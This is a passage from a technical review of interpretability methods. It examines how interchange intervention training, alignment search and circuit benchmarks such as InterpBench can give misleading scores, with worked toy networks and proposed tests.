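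### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have mostly used *InterpBench* as ground truth. In 2026, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* added descriptions of 163 components in 84 of its circuits to test whether language models can explain what components do. That is fewer than two per circuit on average, so most of the circuits are very simple.

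*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests three methods for finding circuits on the 16 main networks. Between 72% and 81% of the methods' errors are missed connections in the known circuit. The methods add few false connections, which weakly supports the claim that little of importance happens outside the circuits.

*MIB* reports a more puzzling result from a network its researchers trained with a known circuit for the two-names task. They scored methods by how well they rank the circuit's connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The best method scored 0.81, but measuring each connection's effect directly by swaps scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 average for random rankings. The researchers suggest that this method had too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may miss joint effects. Another possibility is that the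 labelled circuit doesn't fully match the connections the network uses. Strict IIT, at least as Gupta and colleagues use it, penalises whole heads and MLPs and doesn't directly constrain individual connections.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough check of the benchmark so far. To get more networks for training a circuit-finding method, the team applied the SIIT procedure to 30 further programs. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left only eight usable networks. These programs may be harder than the ones already in the benchmark, but the failure rate suggests that strict training is less dependable than the released networks imply.

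Tan and colleagues also examined 84 of the benchmark's 86 released networks, leaving out the two for the two-names task. Of the 84, one was defective and 48 had the same circuits as eight others that they kept, which leaves 35. The benchmark is therefore much less varied than its size suggests, and a success rate averaged over all its networks would count some circuits many times.

### What the finding means for the earlier experiments

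Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, and their causal models account for the whole computation. Most of the earlier experiments used larger or different networks with causal models that describe only a few intermediate steps, so the finding doesn't show how much outside components contribute in those networks. It does show that a high interchange score isn't enough to rule out such a contribution, and the papers on digits, navigation, sentence pairs, distillation and classifier explanations don't report a systematic test for it.

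Two other experiments came closer to testing the components outside the alignment. For unseen tokens, the spelling experiment took the unaligned half of the vector from a random substitute token, which works much like a resample ablation. Zur and colleagues measured the influence that bypassed the aligned directions in CLIP.

Coarser causal models also make the test harder to define. In *InterpBench*, everything outside the circuit should be irrelevant. But the causal model in the sentence-pair experiment has only one intermediate variable, the relation between the verb phrases, and BERT still has to process the subjects and their quantifiers somewhere. Swapping unaligned components at random would often change the answer because the task needs some of them. Adding the strictness loss to BERT's training would penalise those same components.

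The base and source would have to differ only in their verb phrases. Keeping the aligned vector from the base and taking every other vector in that layer from the source gives the same state as an ordinary swap with base and source reversed, so a high interchange score already covers this case. New information would come from individual heads and MLPs in later layers.

A component there may legitimately pass on the relation that it received from the aligned vector. To separate such relays from a bypass, one could proceed as follows:

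1. Run BERT on the source, but set the aligned vector to its value on the base, and store the activation of one later component.
2. Run BERT on the base and insert the stored activation.
3. Check whether the answer changes. If it does, the component is using information about the verb phrases that didn't come through the aligned vector.
4. Repeat this for groups of components, to detect backups.
5. Apply the same test to networks trained with data augmentation and with the ordinary task loss, for comparison.

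BERT has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so testing all of them on 1,000 pairs would take about 156,000 runs with inserted activations, which is modest compared with training on a million swaps. The main difficulty would be obtaining the trained networks and choosing suitable pairs.

The other experiments would need different versions of the test:

| Experiment | What the alignment leaves out | A suitable test |
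|---|---|---|
| Digits | All the layers after the swap | Add a variable for the selected digit, align it with a later layer, and swap the rest of that layer |
| Navigation | The encoded words and grid cells that the decoder keeps reading | Keep both distances fixed and swap in another grid for the decoder to read |
| Classifier explanations | The vectors of the other words, and later layers | Change one concept in the text, keep its slice fixed, and swap later components |
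| Distillation with the full alignment | No layer | Compare the effects of matching components in student and teacher |

The navigation test would probably be the most informative. In the causal model, the grid affects the route only through the two distances. If changing the grid while holding both distances fixed changed the actions, that would confirm that the decoder bypasses the distances, as its results on long sequences suggest.

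## Testing whether the interchange score itself can mislead

Even when no component outside the alignment interferes, a high interchange intervention accuracy may not show that a network runs the causal model's algorithm. The search for an alignment may be flexible enough to fit any algorithm, the swaps may put the network into states that no input produces, and a good average may hide a group of inputs on which the causal model fails. Researchers have mostly raised these objections about networks analysed after ordinary training. IIT largely avoids the problem of flexible alignments, but it makes the problem of unnatural states worse, because training can shape how the network responds to them. Averages can hide failures with or without IIT.

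### Alignments found by search

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the search for an alignment in a trained network "what-then-where", because researchers first choose an algorithm and then look for where the network might run it.

A search over individual neurons can miss structure that is there. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives an example, another network for Boolean AND, whose hidden neurons mix the two inputs:

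$$H_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8.$$

All four answers are correct. With (F, T) as the base and (T, T) as the source, swapping the first variable makes the causal model output True. The network takes H₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps H₂ = 0.94 from the base, so its output is −0.26, which means False. But the weights only rotate the input by 20 degrees, so undoing the rotation recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation puts the network in exactly the state it has on (T, T), and it outputs True.

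Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Rotate the hidden vectors of base and source with the same matrix.
2. Overwrite some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's answer, and update only the matrix.

DAS uses the IIT loss to train the map and leaves the network unchanged. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates a variable needs.

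DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy on a small, ordinarily trained network that judges whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind (both equal or both unequal). It also reached 100% on a language model fine-tuned on sentence pairs that differ in one word, where the variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the language model's representation of this relation could be decomposed into the identities of the two words. The swap had moved both words together, so the relation between them moved too. The same could happen under IIT. In the experiment on quantified sentences, the vector at the verb may contain the two verb phrases instead of the relation between them, and swapping that variable alone can't show which it contains.

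### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly limited map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit any algorithm fits any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
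- For every possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each hidden state identifies its input, so an unlimited map can work out from that state whatever value the algorithm would have computed. Some hidden state produces each possible answer, so the map can also send each mixture of swapped coordinates to a state that gives the desired answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to supply distinct states.

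Sutter and colleagues also tested how far this happens with maps that are trainable in practice: single neurons, rotations, and invertible neural networks, which are non-linear. On the task with two pairs of objects, the score for rotations dropped sharply at the network's third layer, while the non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every layer. In the best of five runs, the non-linear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover because that network can't do the task.

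In the language model experiments, Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet with random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange accuracy under the non-linear map. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy from the beginning. The linear map followed the model's task performance more closely, although its interchange accuracy was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

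The standard reply is to test the map on new data, but the result depends heavily on which new data is used. The scores above come from held-out examples, so an ordinary split didn't expose the problem. The map failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. They point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or that it will generalize. Non-linear maps also don't succeed everywhere in practice. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, from May 2026, a map learned through swaps worked mainly at middle layers. There is still no agreed limit on how flexible a map should be.

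This objection hardly applies to most IIT experiments, because they align variables directly with plain sets of neurons, such as a quadrant, a slice or the vector of one token, with no map in between. The CLIP experiment is an exception because it trained the directions for its variable together with the network, though only linear ones.

Choosing the site by its results, as in the digit and causal-proxy experiments, can also inflate a score, but it adds much less flexibility than fitting a rotation. The causal-proxy search, which used test data, covered at most 30 combinations of layer and slice width, whereas a rotation of BERT's 768-dimensional vector has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters.

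IIT moves the flexibility into the network's lower layers, which training adjusts until the site fits. Those layers are part of the network and run on every input, so whatever computes the variable after IIT is inside the network. In the random Pythia models, the map computed the variable.

### Hidden states that no input produces

As in the AND network, a swap can create a hidden state that no real input produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can produce a convincing but misleading result when researchers swap along a direction instead of swapping whole neurons. A direction v can combine two unrelated directions, one along which hidden states differ between inputs without affecting the output, and another along which they never vary but a change could affect the output. Swapping along v uses the difference along the first to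 change the hidden state along the second, which can change the output.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden neurons are H₁ = x, H₂ = 0 and H₃ = x, and its output is 2H₂ + H₃. H₁ has no effect, H₂ is always zero, and H₃ does the work. The table shows two swaps with a base of 1 and a source of 5:

| State | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
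| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap of H₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along the diagonal between H₁ and H₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The diagonal direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Base and source differ by 4/√2 along it, so the swap raises H₁ and H₂ by 2 each, and the output then equals the source's number. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so interchange accuracy is 100% even though the ordinary computation does not use this direction.

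Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2, on the two-name task. A direction inside one of its MLP layers seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer hardly matters for the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, and this one passed further tests. In a second case, they argue that such dormant routes explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing layers that don't store it.

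Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS and IIT, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information, and note that one can also see the copying network as computing x − x + x.

Their technical argument concerns the test for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect through the next layer's weights and checks whether swapping along the rest still works. They apply it to H₃, the neuron that carries the input to the output. The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a genuine direction. However, this happens only if the remaining part isn't rescaled. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length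 1, and that this makes the apparent illusion larger. But swapping along the rescaled direction gives 5. The rescaled test would also give 5 for the misleading diagonal, because the network has only one output, so the copying network can't settle whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In GPT-2, the directions in the MLP layers reached an interchange accuracy of 0.0% to 4.2%, while the direction in the residual stream reached about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. If the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half but the model's answer stays the same. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues recommend training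 on many examples and testing on different ones.

So interchange accuracy can be fooled in principle, but in the GPT-2 example it gave the right warning.

A swap can produce a state that no input produces without being misleading. As the table shows, swapping H₃ also does this, since H₁ and H₃ are otherwise always equal. The misleading swap is different because its effect runs through H₂, which is inactive on every real input.

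Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) generalize this distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They first show that unnatural states are common. Suppose that the ordinary states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. If one input puts the first neuron at its extreme and another input puts the second at its extreme, combining those two values gives a state √2 r from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, some states will fall outside almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes, because each neuron can take its values independently of the others only in such a box. Unnatural states are therefore common under IIT's swaps too.

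Grant and colleagues call the difference harmless if it has no effect on later layers, at least for claims about the computation as a whole. The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are units or directions that are inactive on ordinary inputs and affect the output only after an intervention. Grant and colleagues also construct a case in which the harm depends on context. A changed state gives the expected answer while another signal is below 0.75, but above that the network gives a third answer, which would ordinarily require a signal of 1. A swap can therefore give the expected answer in every context that researchers try and still fail in others.

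### Whether IIT teaches a separate response to swaps

Interchange intervention training (IIT) changes a network's weights, so it could create a hidden pathway that gives the right answers after swaps. In a finished network, such a pathway would have to exist already, by accident.

Here is an artificial example. A network has to output the value of a variable V. The aligned neuron A holds V, and so does a spare neuron R. Two more units compute the difference between them:

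$$U_1 = \max(0, A - R), \qquad U_2 = \max(0, R - A), \qquad \text{output} = R + U_1 - U_2.$$

With a value of 3 on the base and 12 on the source, the network behaves as follows:

| Run | A | R | U₁ | U₂ | Output | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A from the source | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| R from the source | 3 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| A from the source, U₁ and U₂ held at 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
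| R, U₁ and U₂ from the source | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

On ordinary inputs, U₁ and U₂ have no effect, and the answer comes from R. After a swap of A, they detect the mismatch and correct the answer, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Strict IIT would not detect a problem either, as long as it swaps outside components one at a time. The problem appears in the last two rows, the second of which is the kind of joint swap that Anders and Garriga-Alonso added to strict training.

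Because the output always equals A, it is fair to describe the network's behaviour under single swaps as reading A in a roundabout way. But that description would mislead someone who wanted to know which units produce the answer on ordinary inputs, for example to remove the rest.

None of the main IIT experiments tests for such a route, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the navigation task, IIT improved ordinary accuracy on new size phrases, so training on swaps must have changed how the network handles ordinary commands, though not necessarily through the aligned slice. The causal proxies are more ambiguous, because training made their slices respond to swaps but hardly changed their ordinary accuracy. This result would be expected whether IIT added a response to swaps and left ordinary processing largely unchanged, or reorganised both.

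A direct check would be to find the units that become active after swaps but never on ordinary inputs, hold them at their ordinary values, and repeat the swaps. If the interchange score fell sharply, the original score would have depended on a pathway that ordinary processing never uses. Grant and colleagues suggest a similar check of which units become active.

They also propose a remedy in training, the counterfactual latent loss. Let ĥ be the hidden state after a swap, and let h* be the average of ordinary states in which the causal model's variables have the values that the swap was meant to produce. The loss pulls the two together:

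$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^*).$$

Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters. When the loss was given a small weight, the swapped states moved closer to ordinary ones and interchange accuracy did not fall. In a synthetic task, they trained the alignment using only a modified version of the loss. A measure of the distance between swapped and ordinary states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with less divergence also transferred better to new classes, where divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

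In these experiments the loss trains only the alignment, while the network stays fixed. Adding the loss to IIT looks promising. In the artificial example, if A and R were in the same layer, it would penalise the gap between them after a swap and so discourage the spare copy. But the loss needs ordinary inputs with the intended combination of values. In the digit and navigation tasks, the most useful swaps create the combinations withheld from training, so there would be no ordinary states to compare them with. Grant and colleagues also caution that reducing the distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways disappear.

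### Averages over inputs that behave differently

The interchange score is an average, so it can stay high even if the causal model always fails on a small group of inputs. If 1% of inputs fail every swap, whether as base or source, the score falls by only about two percentage points.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* looks for such groups among the inputs that the network answers correctly. It draws a graph with one node for each of these inputs and joins two inputs with an edge if swaps in both directions match the causal model for every variable. It then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible edges exist, and trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

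Their first test used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are simple comparisons between tokens. They deliberately aligned the final answer with an early site, and the interchange accuracy was about 78%. The graph showed that the alignment worked when "a and b" was false. In that case the answer is c, so the site probably held c and not the answer.

A short calculation supports this reading, assuming that a, b and c are independent and each true half the time. If the site had no effect, 53% of random swaps would match. If it held only c, 81% would, close to the reported 78%. The researchers recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure, which also ruled out the equivalent "(a or c) and (b or c)". The 78% score thus came from a precise representation of something other than the proposed variable.

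The other two tests used pretrained models:

| Model and variable | Inputs where the alignment works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, position of the item asked about in a list of ten | The first three positions and the last | 24% of all pairs joined by an edge; 90% accuracy within groups sorted by position, 98% when sorted by the model's internal features |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language spoken in a city | English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, as separate groups | 14.3% overall accuracy; about 98% within each of the two groups |

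The Gemma result is informative because swaps between different positions should change the answer. The Llama result is much weaker evidence, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a network unaffected by the swap would pass. The researchers themselves conclude that the alignment fails across languages. The GPT-2 test has the same problem. Inputs with "a and b" true also form a high-scoring group, but their answer is always True, so no swap within the group should change it. Each group therefore needs its own comparison with a network on which swaps have no effect.

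All three tests analyse networks after training, but the method doesn't require that. The method would be most useful for the middling scores in the navigation task. The best network's interchange accuracy of 75% on new size phrases could mean occasional errors everywhere, or perfect behaviour on most grids and complete failure on one kind. These two possibilities would have very different implications for whether IIT installed the size variable. But the method needs a proposed causal model to start from, and its experiments mostly involve a single variable.

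### Held-out swaps for a network trained on swaps

Interchange accuracy was first used to measure networks that had not been trained on swaps. Such a network would not be expected to respond correctly to a swap unless its structure matched the causal model, so a high score with a simple alignment is informative. IIT optimises the same score, so a high score on new base and source inputs after IIT shows only that the learned response extends to more inputs of the same kind. It doesn't show that the network would behave as the causal model does under any other intervention.

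A fairer test would use kinds of swap that training left out:

| Held-out swap | Problem that it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Words, names or objects that appear in no training swap | Responses tied to particular inputs |
| Two variables at once, after training on one at a time | Faults that single swaps never trigger |
| Sources with the base's value of the variable but different in everything else | A site that carries more than its variable |
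| Swaps that should produce the same variable values as some real input | Units that are active after the swap but silent on that input |
| A variable that no training swap changed | Structure limited to the places that training targeted |

The spelling experiment already contains a successful test in this spirit, with averaged letter vectors that no training swap had used.

All of these tests should count only swaps that are supposed to change the answer, except when testing that the answer stays the same. The comparison also needs to be fair to the other networks, which may store the variable at a different site. One could run the same linear search on them and on the IIT network, with the same data and the same number of candidate sites, and then score the resulting alignments on inputs that the search didn't use.

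The test with an untrained variable is the most demanding. In the navigation task, for example, one could train on swaps of the horizontal distance, then use such a search to find the vertical distance and test swaps of that. If the network passed and an ordinarily trained network did clearly worse, the result would be strong evidence, because no loss would have taught the network how to respond to vertical swaps. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the network might handle vertical movement in another valid way.
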